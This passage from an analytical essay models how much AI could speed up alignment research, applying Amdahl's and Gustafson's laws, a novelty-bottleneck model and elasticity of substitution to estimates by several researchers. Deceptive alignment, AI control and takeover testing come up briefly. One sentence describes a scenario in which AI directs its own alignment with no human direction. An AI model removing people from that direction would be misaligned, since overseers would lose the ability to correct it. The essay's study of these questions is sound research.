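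One commenter on the post agreed that researchers waste a lot of time on menial work, but didn't think it was easy to automate. The commenter already had quick feedback from experiments, and expected further gains more from better infrastructure and search methods than from agents. It might also be possible to learn how settings interact without trying every combination. If so, the team could have achieved part of the 3–5x gain without AI agents, and a comparison with its old way of working would overstate AI's contribution.

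In an update two months later, Braun said the 3–5x figure still seemed right for the work it was based on, but acknowledged generalizing too far from it. The team had since moved from toy models to real ones. Sweeps that used to take less than an hour now took more than three, and the metrics were less clear. Researchers had to think hard about which variants made the most sense before running any. For this stage, Braun expected 6 to 12 months of work on tools to give a speedup of only 1.5–2x.

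The longer training runs reduce the speedup because an agent can start a run as soon as the last one ends but can't shorten it. The less clear metrics also reduce it, since the agent can no longer go through several rounds by checking a few numbers when someone has to work out what they mean.

Both of Braun's figures compare research using the future tools with research a year before. In the original post, Braun thought AI might already have sped up the latest month or two of toy-model work by 1.5–2x. Better tools would thus only speed up real-model work by about as much as AI might already have sped up toy-model work.

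A project that goes through both stages will gain less than the average of the two speedups. Suppose each stage takes half the original time, and AI speeds up the toy-model stage 4x and the real-model stage 1.75x. The project then takes 0.5/4 + 0.5/1.75 = 41% of the original time, a speedup of 2.4x, while the average of the two speedups is 2.9x. The real-model stage matters more because it takes up most of the remaining time. It is also where researchers learn whether a method works on models that people actually use.

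### Doubling the speed of judgment

AI might also help people with the judgment steps. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, estimated how much it might help with formalization, which means turning a vague concern into a precise question that researchers can study. One example is defining "deceptive alignment" (when an AI only pretends to share its developers' goals) precisely enough to write a test and be confident that it measures the right thing.

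The memo appeared in March 2026, when the best models included GPT-5.4 Pro. Africa expected AI to take over nearly all well-specified execution within 6 to 12 months, but to speed up formalization only about 2x, with no step change for 18 months. A model can propose 20 definitions, but a person still has to judge which one captures the concern. Africa considered formalization the main bottleneck for the five research agendas of the team behind the memo. In three of them, the team explicitly said it had not yet found the right precise questions. Africa called the quantitative evidence about AI's ability to formalize "thin", so the 2x estimate is an informed guess.

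If people could do all their judging in half the time, the ceiling would double, from 5x to 10x for a judgment share of 20%. But Africa expected AI to help only at the margins with strategic judgment, such as deciding which research directions are worth pursuing. If the 20% consists of 15% formalization and 5% strategic judgment, and AI halves only the formalization time, people still need 12.5% of the original time and the ceiling is 8x.

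Africa's 18 months end in about September 2027, and some forecasters expect faster change. Lifland and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that the superhuman AI researcher described in AI 2027 will likely arrive during 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Both forecasts could be right, because an AI could be excellent at choosing experiments that make models more capable and still be a poor judge of what "deceptive alignment" ought to mean.

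### How much of the original time remains

Research that goes S times faster takes 1/S of the original working time, so an estimate of the speedup is also an estimate of that fraction.

| Estimate | AI in mind | Speedup | Original time remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on cyborgism, 2023 | Language models as writing and thinking tools | Under 1.5x | Over 67% |
| McAleese, 2023 | Below human level | About 2x | 50% |
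| McAleese's paper scenario, 2023 | Writes whole papers | 100x | 1% |
| The same, with 10 more hours of human judgment | Writes whole papers | 9.1x | 11% |
| Braun, toy models, 2025 | Models of mid-2025 with better tools | 3–5x | 20–33% |
| Braun, slightly better models, 2025 | Does more cycles alone and offers better ideas | 10x | 10% |
| Braun, real models, 2025 | Models of mid-2025 with better tools | 1.5–2x | 50–67% |
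| Africa, formalization only, 2026 | Models of the next 18 months | About 2x | 50% of the time spent on formalization |

For a whole project, the remaining time is an upper bound on the judgment share, provided that the judgment steps take as long as before. Those steps have to fit into the remaining time, along with whatever execution AI has not made instantaneous and any new work such as checking the AI's output. With j for the judgment share, g for the speedup of execution and an extra term c for the new work (as a fraction of the original time), Amdahl's formula becomes

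1/S = j + (1 − j)/g + c

If the new work is ignored, an estimate of 2x implies a judgment share of 25% if execution becomes 3 times faster, 44% if it becomes 10 times faster, and 50% only if it becomes instantaneous. A person who expects 2x from a weak AI could thus consistently expect close to 4x from a much stronger one, even if people still did all the same judging. This is one reason not to treat the guesses from 2023 as ceilings.

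The bound fails when AI takes over some of the judging or speeds it up. Braun's 10x speedup leaves 10% of the original time, but judgment could have taken 30% of the original time if agents take over two-thirds of the judging. The same problem affects the 3–5x estimate. In Braun's estimates, the remaining time limits only the judging that people still do, which may be much less than they did before.

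No forecast in the table reaches 10x while people still do all the judgment steps at their old speed. The adjusted paper scenario comes close, but only because it assumes that people spend 10 hours choosing and interpreting and that the AI writes instantly.

### Differences between kinds of research

Braun's two figures suggest that a single estimate for all alignment research would not mean much. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, published by the research organization Forethought, gives no speedups but offers a useful division:

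- Empirical research designs and runs experiments once people have settled what they are aiming for.
- Conceptual research works out what to aim for, how to achieve it and how to measure it.
- Direct alignment work makes particular AI systems more aligned, for example by auditing their training data or monitoring them during training.

Cotton-Barratt thinks that empirical research is the most obvious fit for current AI, and that conceptual research is harder to automate because it offers few verifiable signs of progress. Cotton-Barratt counts designing benchmarks and metrics as conceptual, although in practice researchers do it alongside experiments and often find it the hardest part. By this division, Braun's project became more conceptual when it moved to real models. The team still ran experiments but could no longer assume that its metrics measured the right thing.

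frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, makes a similar point about "number-go-up" tasks, whose results anyone can check with a numerical score. Making a model more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around its safety training) is one example. People can delegate such tasks even to an AI they don't trust, but they still have to decide which scores are worth raising and why. Some questions are hard to turn into a score at all, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

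Direct alignment work could have a very low judgment share where the same decision applies many times. Once people have decided what makes a training example harmful, AI can screen a million examples by that standard. In Cotton-Barratt's most extreme version of direct work, however, people no longer direct the process, and an AI that already cares about being aligned reflects on its own training updates and uses them to become more aligned.

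*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, posted on the EA Forum after the release of Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, forecasts the order in which ten research areas will reach a 10x speedup, meaning ten years of progress in one year. Five areas concern safety and five concern making AI more capable. Its author and three AI models rated every area from 1 to 10 on seven factors. Each area's score is a weighted average of these ratings, and a higher score means that AI should speed up the area sooner.

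The two factors with the most weight are the quality of feedback and whether labor or compute limits progress. A high compute rating means labor is the main limit, so extra AI labor should help. The last column below shows the scores recalculated without the compute factor.

| Safety area | Engineering rather than insight | Feedback quality | Labor rather than compute as the limit | Overall score | Score without the compute factor |
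|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability evaluations (testing whether a model could do serious harm) | 7.6 | 3.6 | 7.6 | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| AI control (preventing harm even from a misaligned model) | 6.1 | 4.4 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Interpretability | 4.6 | 3.9 | 7.9 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people can't easily check) | 5.0 | 3.9 | 6.8 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Alignment theory | 1.5 | 1.4 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 1.6 |

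The safety areas average 5.2 and the capability areas 6.5, so the author expects most capability research to reach 10x before safety research does. Agent scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it act as an agent) scores highest at 7.4, followed by efficiency in training and running models at 7.1. Results in both areas are easy to verify.

The forecast leaves out human bottlenecks, and a field could reach its 10x through full automation. The compute factor is misleading for research that people direct. Alignment theory gets the maximum score of 10 on it because the field needs labor and hardly any compute, but most of that labor is insight, which people would keep doing themselves. Removing the factor lowers alignment theory's score from 4.0 to 1.6, leaves the order of the five safety areas unchanged, and widens the gap between the safety and capability averages from 1.2 points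 to 3.2.

These are rough numbers. The author spent about a week on the forecast and was quite uncertain about the weights. The scores only rank the areas, so an area with twice the score of another will not necessarily speed up twice as much.

One commenter thought the forecast underrated safety research. Future AI may do well at tasks that take hours but fail at tasks that take months. Capability researchers will then need slow tests on long tasks to see whether a new model is better, but many safety experiments can stay short. Researchers can't give an AI enough power to take over and watch whether it does, so they already rely on quicker, indirect tests. Short tests would help AI run experiments quickly, but the people directing the research would still have to judge whether a model's behavior in a brief test is good evidence of what it would do with real power.

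## Whether human effort grows with the volume of research

A group that gets faster tools may use them to take on more research instead of finishing the same research sooner. It might test an idea on fifty models instead of two, or pursue ten ideas instead of one. Amdahl's law doesn't cover this case because it assumes a fixed amount of work. The maximum speedup keeps rising with the amount of research if directing it takes people no more time than before, but stays at the limit given by Amdahl's law if their time grows in proportion.

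### Gustafson's law

In the 1980s Gustafson worked at Sandia National Laboratories, which had a computer with 1,024 processors. Three of the laboratory's programs ran 1,016 to 1,021 times faster on it than they would have on one processor. Amdahl's law seemed to rule this out, because the programs spent 0.4% to 0.8% of their time on sequential steps, and even 0.4% would limit the speedup to 250x.

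Gustafson's explanation was that the problems had grown with the computer. People simulate a physical system in finer detail, for example, until the run takes about as long as it used to. The finer detail adds parallel work, but loading the program and reading in the data take no longer than before. If s is the sequential share of the time on a machine with N processors, a single processor would need s + (1 − s)N times as long for the same work, so

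speedup = s + (1 − s)N

This is Gustafson's law. With a serial fraction s of 0.4% and 1,024 processors, it gives a speedup of 1,020x, and adding processors raises the speedup without limit.

Gustafson's law is consistent with Amdahl's. Gustafson's figures of 0.4% to 0.8% are the sequential share of running time on 1,024 processors, but Amdahl's formula needs the share on a single processor, just as it needs the share of research time that human judgment took before AI help. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* (Shi, 1996) converts the figures to a sequential share of only 0.0004% to 0.0008% on a single processor. With those shares, Amdahl's formula gives the same thousandfold speedups. Gustafson's conclusion still depends on the assumption that the sequential part doesn't grow with the problem, which he called a first approximation.

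The equivalent condition for research is that judgment takes no more time in total when there is more research to judge. Suppose a project takes 400 hours without AI, including 40 hours of judgment, and a group then does 100 times as much research. Without AI, this would take 40,000 hours.

| How judgment time grows | Judgment for 100 times as much research | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 40 hours | 1,000x |
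| With the square root of the volume | 400 hours | 100x |
| In proportion to the volume | 4,000 hours | 10x |

These ceilings assume that every extra hour of research is as valuable as the first. That assumption is generous, because groups usually do their most valuable experiments first.

In some research, human effort hardly grows with the volume of work, while in other research it grows roughly in proportion. Repeating an experiment with ten times as many training runs adds a lot of execution but hardly any judgment, because people still interpret one average, now with a smaller margin of error. Anthropic reports that in an engineering case from April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. All the fixes served one goal, and the error rate showed whether they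 were working. In the emergent misalignment project, by contrast, each new control dataset tested a different explanation. Someone had to think of the explanation and interpret the result, so twice as many such experiments would have needed about twice as much thought.

### The novelty bottleneck

Liang argues that human effort usually grows in proportion to the work. His "novelty bottleneck" model treats a task as a sequence of E decisions and divides human effort into four parts:

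- Specification means telling the AI what to do. People only have to do this for novel decisions, where the AI can't reliably predict what they want. If a fraction ν of the decisions are novel (the novelty fraction), specification takes effort proportional to νE.
- Checking means inspecting the output. Liang assumes that people have to look at some minimum fraction of it, so this effort grows with E.
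- Correction means fixing errors. Small errors add up and the work drifts away from what people intended, so they have to step in at regular intervals. A task twice as long needs twice as many interventions.
- Decomposition means dividing the task into pieces that the AI can handle, and a longer task has more pieces.

How often people need to check an AI's work depends on how reliable the AI is. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. If people want each stretch between checks to have at least an 80% chance of being error-free, they have to check every 22 steps. With an agent that is right 99.9% of the time, they can wait 223 steps. Better agents need far fewer checks, but the number of checks still doubles when the number of steps in the task doubles.

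Adding up the four parts gives

H = (ν + c₁ + c₂ + c₃) × E

where H is total human effort and c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the effort per decision for checking, correction and decomposition. A better AI lowers the numbers in the brackets. As long as any of them is above zero, H grows in proportion to E. Only when all four reach zero, so that the AI needs no help at all, does human effort stop growing with the task. Liang predicts a sudden change from one case to the other, with nothing in between.

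The result rests on five assumptions, and Liang discusses how each could fail.

| Assumption | Consequence if it fails, according to Liang |
|---|---|
| The decisions are roughly independent | One high-level decision can settle many others, so effort may grow more slowly than the task |
| Each decision is either novel or routine, and the novel fraction is constant | Partly predictable decisions soften the sudden change, but effort still grows in proportion to the task |
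| Checking requires people to inspect the output | Automated tests or formal proofs can keep the effort of checking constant |
| People know what they want before the work starts | In exploratory work they find out along the way, so they have to stay involved throughout |
| The AI doesn't learn during the task | The novel fraction falls as the task goes on, and specification may grow much more slowly than the task |

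Liang then simulated tasks of 10 to 5,000 decisions. The program randomly determined whether each decision was novel, whether the agent got it right, and, if not, whether the agent caught the error. Specifying a novel decision took 1 unit of human effort, and correcting an error that the agent had missed took 2.

| Agent | Novel decisions | Right on routine decisions | Right on novel decisions | Own errors caught | Human effort per decision |
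|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10% | 95% | 30% | 0% | 0.377 |
| Basic | 30% | 95% | 30% | 0% | 0.841 |
| Basic | 80% | 95% | 30% | 0% | 1.990 |
| More capable | 30% | 99% | 70% | 80% | 0.360 |

At 30% novelty, the more capable agent lowers human effort per decision from 0.841 to 0.360, so the same effort covers 2.3 times as many decisions. The comparison is with a less capable agent, not with working without AI, because Liang didn't simulate people doing the task alone.

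Specification accounts for 0.30 of the remaining 0.360. Even an agent that never made a mistake and needed no checking would leave that 0.30 if people still had to specify 30% of the decisions. The basic agent needs almost as little help as the capable one if only 10% of the decisions are novel. Making more of the work predictable, for example by writing down conventions and standards, can therefore help as much as a better model.

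### How the model could be wrong

Liang builds most of the result into the assumptions and calls the derivation "essentially bookkeeping". The total grows in proportion to E because each of its four terms does. The simulation can't test this, because it draws every decision from the same probabilities. The figure of 0.841 is easy to reproduce by hand. Specification takes 0.30 units of effort per decision and checking takes 0.05. The agent gets 24.5% of the decisions wrong, and correcting them adds an average of 0.49 per decision.

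Liang thinks the prediction most likely to be wrong is that human effort must be either proportional to the volume of research or fixed, with nothing in between. It would most likely fail because agents learn within a task. Suppose the chance that a decision needs human input is 1 for the first decision, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. A task of 1,000 decisions then needs about 7 inputs, and a task of 10,000 needs about 10. At a constant 30%, they would need 300 and 3,000. If the agent learns more slowly, so that the chance is 1 divided by the square root of the decision's number, they need about 62 and 199. In March 2026 Liang knew of no system that learned like this. Agents could keep earlier corrections in their context, the text they work from, but their weights did not change during a task.

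Such learning reduces only the effort of specification. If checking still takes 0.05 units of effort per decision, a task of 10,000 decisions takes 500 units of checking and only 10 of specification. Total effort would be much lower than before, but it would still grow in proportion to the size of the task.

The model could also fail because many tasks are hierarchical. When Betley had GPT-4o rate every training example for how suspicious it looked, one decision covered thousands of examples, and doubling the number would have required hardly any more thought. Liang accepts that hierarchy can save a lot of effort, but argues that short instructions often leave out preferences that people discover only when they see the work. Someone who tells an agent to "build an app that earns $100,000 a year" may not think to rule out legally gray apps until the agent proposes one. An instruction to find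 out whether an AI model deceives its developers leaves even more undecided, including what counts as deception.

Checking can grow more slowly than the number of results if people check a random sample. If 60 randomly chosen results are all sound, people can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the results are unsound, whether there are 1,000 results or 100,000. But they still wouldn't know which of the unchecked results are unsound, and among 100,000 there could be nearly 5,000 that later work might build on.

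*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing whether people understand the research they are responsible for. Independent auditors would pick a sample of contributions and ask the people behind them to explain the work without AI help. If those people couldn't explain a contribution, work on it would stop until they could. The auditors' workload could stay small as output grew, but the researchers' workload would grow because the auditors might ask about any of their contributions.

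### When output outgrows review

A rapid rise in research output can create months of review work for people. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of coding agents a short description of a topic or field, access to the literature and computing tools, and an instruction to make progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced material for 45 papers and 8 experimental programs. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimated that one person would need about 160 working days to review it all, assuming three working days for each of the 53 items, and thought this estimate was more likely too low than too high.

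The effort of specifying the work hardly grew with the output here, because the agents chose the problems and a short prompt was enough. If people had directed the research, they would have chosen the problems themselves, so they would have had much more to specify and would still have had to review the output.

The other case is a software company that set out to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. These figures imply that the number receiving such a comment rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level, much closer to the growth in reviewers than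 to the growth in pull requests. AI reviewers and approvals without comment covered most of the other pull requests.

The company's output of merged code tripled without a matching increase in human effort, but people also stopped commenting on much of the code. The share of changes that developers later reverted didn't rise, so some of the missing review may have been unnecessary. He et al. caution that reverts don't capture every defect or maintainability problem. Reverts would be an even weaker signal in alignment research, where a wrong conclusion may not cause anything to break.

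*The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) points out that if researchers write k times as many manuscripts and the number of reviewers stays fixed, the time for checking each one falls to about 1/k of what it was. The effort needed per useful result could even rise. In the economic model in Achim's *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), work that is hard to produce helps to separate strong researchers from weak ones, and when it becomes easier to produce, weak researchers can imitate strong ones more easily. A polished paper is then weaker evidence of good research, so reviewers have to examine it more closely.

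Anthropic is more optimistic about volume. It estimates that setting the direction is less than a tenth of the work. It argues that even if Claude never develops good research judgment, people who concentrate on direction and leave the rest to Claude can each direct much more research than before. This is compatible with Liang's model, in which human effort can be proportional to volume and still be small. If direction takes 5% of the original time, each person can direct up to 20 times as much research. But in human-directed assistance, people also interpret the results and evaluate the finished work, which takes time beyond the 5%.

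### Adding more judges

An organization whose people can't keep up with the volume of research can hire more of them. Liang extends the model to a team of n people who divide the work and also have to coordinate and combine their output. The time until the task is finished is

T = cE/n + (β + γτ)n

Here c is the human effort per decision, β the effort of coordinating with each other person, γ the effort of integrating their output, and τ the factor by which AI multiplies each person's output. A larger team reduces the first term and increases the second, so there is a best team size. The table below gives Liang's figures for a task of 5,000 decisions, and its last column is team size multiplied by elapsed time.

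| AI assistance | Assumed effort per decision (c) | Best team size | Elapsed time | Total human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 2x output per person | 0.5 | 60 | 84 | 5,000 |
| 5x output per person | 0.2 | 32 | 63 | 2,000 |
| 10x output per person | 0.1 | 18 | 55 | 1,000 |

With the strongest AI, one person working alone would need about 500 units of time. A team of 18 would finish in 55, but its members would work about 1,000 units in total, because coordination takes up half of their time. If the task becomes four times as large, the best team size and the elapsed time both double, so total human time quadruples.

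The table also shows that AI increases the number of projects finished much more than it shortens any one project. Liang assumes that the strongest AI cuts human effort to a tenth, yet the best team using it finishes the task only 1.8 times sooner than the best team without AI. That team needs 18 people instead of 100, however, so an organization with 100 people could run five or six such teams on separate tasks and complete ten times as many tasks in the same period. The model's input values are invented, and separate teams would need a little coordination in practice, but a tenfold increase in volume is still clearly easier to reach than a tenfold reduction in the time to a particular answer.

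### Research that has to happen in order

Separate teams only help if the research divides into separate tasks. In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares argues that important parts of alignment research don't. In his simplified example, aligning a highly capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that people can do side by side, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people join, so the whole effort takes at least 25 years.

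The numbers are illustrative. Soares expects such long pieces because, in his view, theoretical work depends on having the right concepts, and researchers may have to work with a flawed framework for years before someone sees how to replace it. He thinks observing how current models behave is easier to divide among many people.

A shortage of reviewers is a different problem. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* mentions both, saying that human supervisors could hold back AI research "either by their lack of serial speed or by their small number". In its example, AI systems are equivalent to 15,000 researchers who each work 15 times as fast as a person, so they do 225,000 researcher-months of work every month. If judging that work took people 1% of that time, the project would need 2,250 full-time supervisors. Finding that many would be very hard, but adding supervisors would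 solve the shortage.

More researchers would not make sequential work faster. Suppose a researcher alternates between 15 days of execution and one day of thinking about the result. AI that does the execution 15 times as fast shortens each cycle from 16 days to 2, an 8x speedup. Ten researchers could run ten separate lines of research this way, but a question that takes 20 cycles, each depending on the one before, would still take 40 days, 20 of them spent thinking. Liang points out that an AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could fit a year of successive insights into a few days. When people direct the AI, the insights that decide the next step come at human speed.

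The share of research that requires human judgment can't be inferred directly from Soares's 25 years, because those years could include a lot of calculation and experiment that AI would shorten. If half of each step were execution, making execution instantaneous would cut the minimum to 12.5 years. How soon an answer can arrive depends on the length of the chain and on how much AI can shorten each step, which is limited by the judgment share.

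One commenter objected that all of Soares's examples came from mathematics and theory, and that engineering is much easier to do in parallel, as rapid technological progress during wars suggests. Someone replied that the examples were theoretical because nobody yet knows how to solve alignment even in principle, and that a great many engineers could work on it at once after someone figures that out. Another commenter thought Soares's argument might not hold if rough, practical methods are good enough to align the next generation of AI, which could then help align the one after that.

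In the emergent misalignment project, some steps had to happen in order and others could have happened at the same time. Nobody could have designed the control experiments before Betley noticed the strange answers. But once the group had a list of possible explanations, different people could have tested them simultaneously. Much empirical alignment research probably has a similar structure, with a few sequential steps and many parallel ones. Conceptual research may require longer sequences of dependent steps, and adding people may also help it less. Soares finds that new researchers with strong ideas of their own tend to start new directions instead of speeding up existing ones.

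To find out which problem it has, a research group could record how long each result waits before someone looks at it and how long that person takes to decide what it means. If results wait for days, the group needs more people to judge them. If someone looks immediately but takes a week to decide, more judges would let the group study more questions but wouldn't answer each one sooner.

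## Whether faster execution can make up for slow human judgment

A group can hire more judges, but it might also need less judgment if experiments became fast enough. Suppose a team has fifty ideas for training a language model not to flatter its users. If each idea takes two weeks to test, the team will think hard about which to try first. If AI can test all fifty over a weekend and a benchmark scores the results, the team can skip most of that thinking and compare the scores.

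Testing every idea instead of choosing the most promising one saves human time only if the results are quick to read. Suppose choosing takes ten hours of discussion, and there is no benchmark, so someone has to read the trained model's answers for two hours to see whether an idea worked. Choosing and testing one idea then takes 12 hours of human time, while testing all fifty takes 100.

Amdahl's law assumes that extra execution cannot replace judgment, even in the case with the benchmark. Economists have a standard way to model such substitution.

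### The elasticity of substitution

A production function is a formula that gives the output from a given amount of each input. Here the inputs are execution and judgment, and the output is research. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If the time needed for a unit of execution falls by 1% relative to a unit of judgment, people who divide their time well will raise the ratio of execution to judgment by about s percent.

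If a team splits its time equally between execution and judgment and then loses a quarter of its judgment, the extra execution needed to make up for the loss depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two. At an elasticity of 0, output falls by a quarter however much execution the team adds. At 0.5, the team needs 50% more execution, and at 1, it needs 33% more. If the team instead loses half of its judgment, doubling execution makes up for the loss at an elasticity of 1, but no amount of execution is enough at 0.5.

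Inputs are called complements if their elasticity is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. Kwa compares strong complements to left and right shoes, and substitutes to butter and margarine.

The numbers above come from the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function, in which s stays the same whatever the amounts of the inputs:

Y = [b × E^r + (1 − b) × J^r]^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

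Y is output, and E and J are the amounts of execution and judgment, all relative to their levels before AI. The share of time that execution took before AI is b, the same quantity as p in Amdahl's formula. At s = 1 the exponent r is zero and the formula breaks down, but as s approaches 1 it turns into a simpler one, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

Y = E^b × J^(1 − b)

In the Cobb-Douglas case, 1% more execution always adds about b percent to output, however much execution there already is.

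Now suppose that AI makes execution g times faster and people redivide their time to get the most research done. The uplift, in the sense of serial labor acceleration, is

U = [b × g^(s − 1) + (1 − b)]^(1/(s − 1))

At s = 0 this becomes 1/((1 − b) + b/g), which is Amdahl's law. In the Cobb-Douglas case it becomes g^b. Kwa applies the formula to research at AI companies, with coding as the work that AI speeds up. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, derives the same formula for any kind of work.

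The elasticity hardly matters for small speedups. In Cunningham's examples, making half of the work 1.1 times faster raises output by 4.8% at an elasticity of 0 and by 5.0% at an elasticity of 2. But making a tenth of the work five times faster raises output by 8.7% at an elasticity of 0, 17.5% at 1 and 40% at 2. Plans for a tenfold speedup of research involve much larger changes than these, so they depend heavily on the elasticity.

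A research group could estimate its elasticity from changes in how it spends its time. If execution used to take half of the group's time and is now ten times faster, it should take 9% of that time at an elasticity of 0, 24% at 0.5, and still 50% at 1.

### Higher ceilings, and how hard they are to reach

When s is below 1, g^(s − 1) approaches zero as execution gets faster, and the uplift approaches

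ceiling = (1 − b)^(−1/(1 − s))

This limit is Amdahl's ceiling raised to the power 1/(1 − s). Kwa does not give the general limit or the figures in the table, but both follow from the formula.

| Judgment share (1 − b) | s = 0 (Amdahl) | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.7 | s = 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.4x | 1.7x | 2.0x | 3.3x | No ceiling |
| 50% | 2x | 2.7x | 4x | 10x | No ceiling |
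| 30% | 3.3x | 5.6x | 11x | 55x | No ceiling |
| 20% | 5x | 10x | 25x | 214x | No ceiling |
| 10% | 10x | 27x | 100x | 2,154x | No ceiling |

The largest judgment share that allows a tenfold speedup rises from 10% under Amdahl's law to 32% at an elasticity of 0.5 and 50% at 0.7. Uncertainty about the elasticity therefore matters at least as much as uncertainty about the judgment share.

Some of these ceilings are too far off for anyone to get near. With a judgment share of 30% and an elasticity of 0.5, making execution 100 times faster gives an uplift of 7.3x, and reaching 10x would take execution about 1,900 times faster. With the same judgment share and an elasticity of 0.7, execution 64 times faster is enough to reach 10x. With a judgment share of 50% and an elasticity of 0.7, the ceiling is just above 10x, but reaching 10x would take execution more than 500 million times faster.

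The table also assumes that people spend the time they save on more judgment. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the same kind of production function for labor and compute, but its ceiling for equal shares and an elasticity of 0.5 is 2x instead of the table's 4x, because saved hours can't be turned into compute. Saved hours can be turned into judgment only if the people who save them are able to judge. If a group's two senior researchers already spend all their time judging and everyone else does execution, faster execution adds no judgment. With equal shares, the ceiling then falls from 4x to 2x at an elasticity of 0.5 and from 10x to 5x at 0.7, and there is no speedup at an elasticity of 0.

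### What an eightfold rise in code implies

Nobody has measured how easily execution can substitute for human judgment (the elasticity of substitution between them). The nearest estimate is Kwa's, which is for substitution between coding and all other research work at Anthropic and starts from the eightfold rise in merged code.

If coding used to take half of people's time, as Kwa assumes, even instantaneous coding would let them do only twice as much other work. If that other work were a strict bottleneck, they would have use for only twice as much code. The eightfold rise in code therefore means either that code partly replaces other work or that people are producing code they have little use for.

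Kwa assumes the former and works out which combinations of elasticity and coding speed would produce eight times as much code.

| Elasticity | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time still spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible | – | – |
| 0.3 | About 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

The uplift is almost the same in every row. At a low elasticity, the little time people now spend on coding implies that coding has become extremely fast, but the extra code is worth less. At a high elasticity, the extra code is worth more, but much of it comes from people spending more hours on coding. These two effects almost cancel when output rises by a factor of about 7.4, and 8 happens to be close to that.

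The other columns do change, and Kwa uses them to put a lower bound on the elasticity. Kwa thinks it reasonable that coding has become less than 23 times faster per hour and that Anthropic's contributors still spend more than 17% of their time on it. Both imply an elasticity of at least 0.5. This bound depends on Kwa's impression of how people at Anthropic spend their time, which the company could check by publishing the actual percentages.

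AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. In a second version of the model, Kwa assumes that the speedup for high-stakes code is only the cube root of the speedup for low-stakes code. If each kind used to take half of the coding time, low-stakes code becomes 22.6 times faster, high-stakes code 2.8 times faster, and the uplift is 2.49x. Across the range of shares that Kwa finds plausible, the uplift is 2.3x to 2.7x. Both versions assume that AI speeds up only coding. If it also makes the other work 1.3 times faster, the simple estimate rises from 2.83x to 3.22x.

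### How much of the new code counts

Kwa discusses three reasons the uplift could be below 2x. The first is that AI may write more lines to do the same thing. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. With the central estimate of 1.83, Anthropic's eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4x and the uplift to between 1.8x and 2.1x. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains more than a factor of two, because output kept rising steeply after AI was writing most of the code.

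Some of the code may also come from Cadillac tasks and be barely useful. At METR, these include building web interfaces, drawing diagrams of project tasks and, in one case, redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Kwa argues that if AI makes people 25 times faster at writing such code and they choose it over their core work, it should be worth at least 4% as much as core code that would take equally long to write by hand.

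That argument fails if people choose badly, which is Kwa's third caveat. Coding with AI can be fun, so researchers may do more of it than helps their research. This is the most serious problem for the elasticity estimate, because Kwa infers the value of code from the time people spend on it. If researchers still spend half their time coding because they enjoy it, their elasticity appears to be 1, even if the extra code adds almost nothing.

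Kwa's note gives a central estimate of about 2.5x uplift, but others at METR disagree with it. Nate Rush agrees that 2x is plausible but thinks Kwa concludes too much from a single metric. Rush suggests that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5x, and "then the argument falls apart".

The bound on the elasticity is even more sensitive to the quality of the code than the uplift is. If people still spend at least 17% of their time coding, eightfold, fourfold and 2.5-fold rises imply elasticities of at least 0.5, 0.36 and 0.2 respectively. With an elasticity of 0.2 and a judgment share of 50%, the ceiling is 2.4x, hardly above Amdahl's 2x. The evidence against a strict bottleneck is therefore weak if the code is poor.

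### From coding to judgment

Even if 0.5 is right for Anthropic, it is the elasticity between code and what Kwa calls "everything else", which covers thinking, writing, running experiments and communication. Code can replace some of that work quite directly, as when a script launches runs that someone used to start by hand, but in such cases one kind of execution is replacing another. The elasticity between execution and judgment could be much lower.

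Elasticity estimates for other pairs of inputs can't replace an estimate for execution and judgment. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity between research labor and compute as either 2.58 or about −0.10, depending on how they set up the model. The second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that the tasks within AI research are complements, with an elasticity between 0 and 1. If judgment's share is 50%, elasticities in that range can give a speedup ceiling of 2x or of 1,000x.

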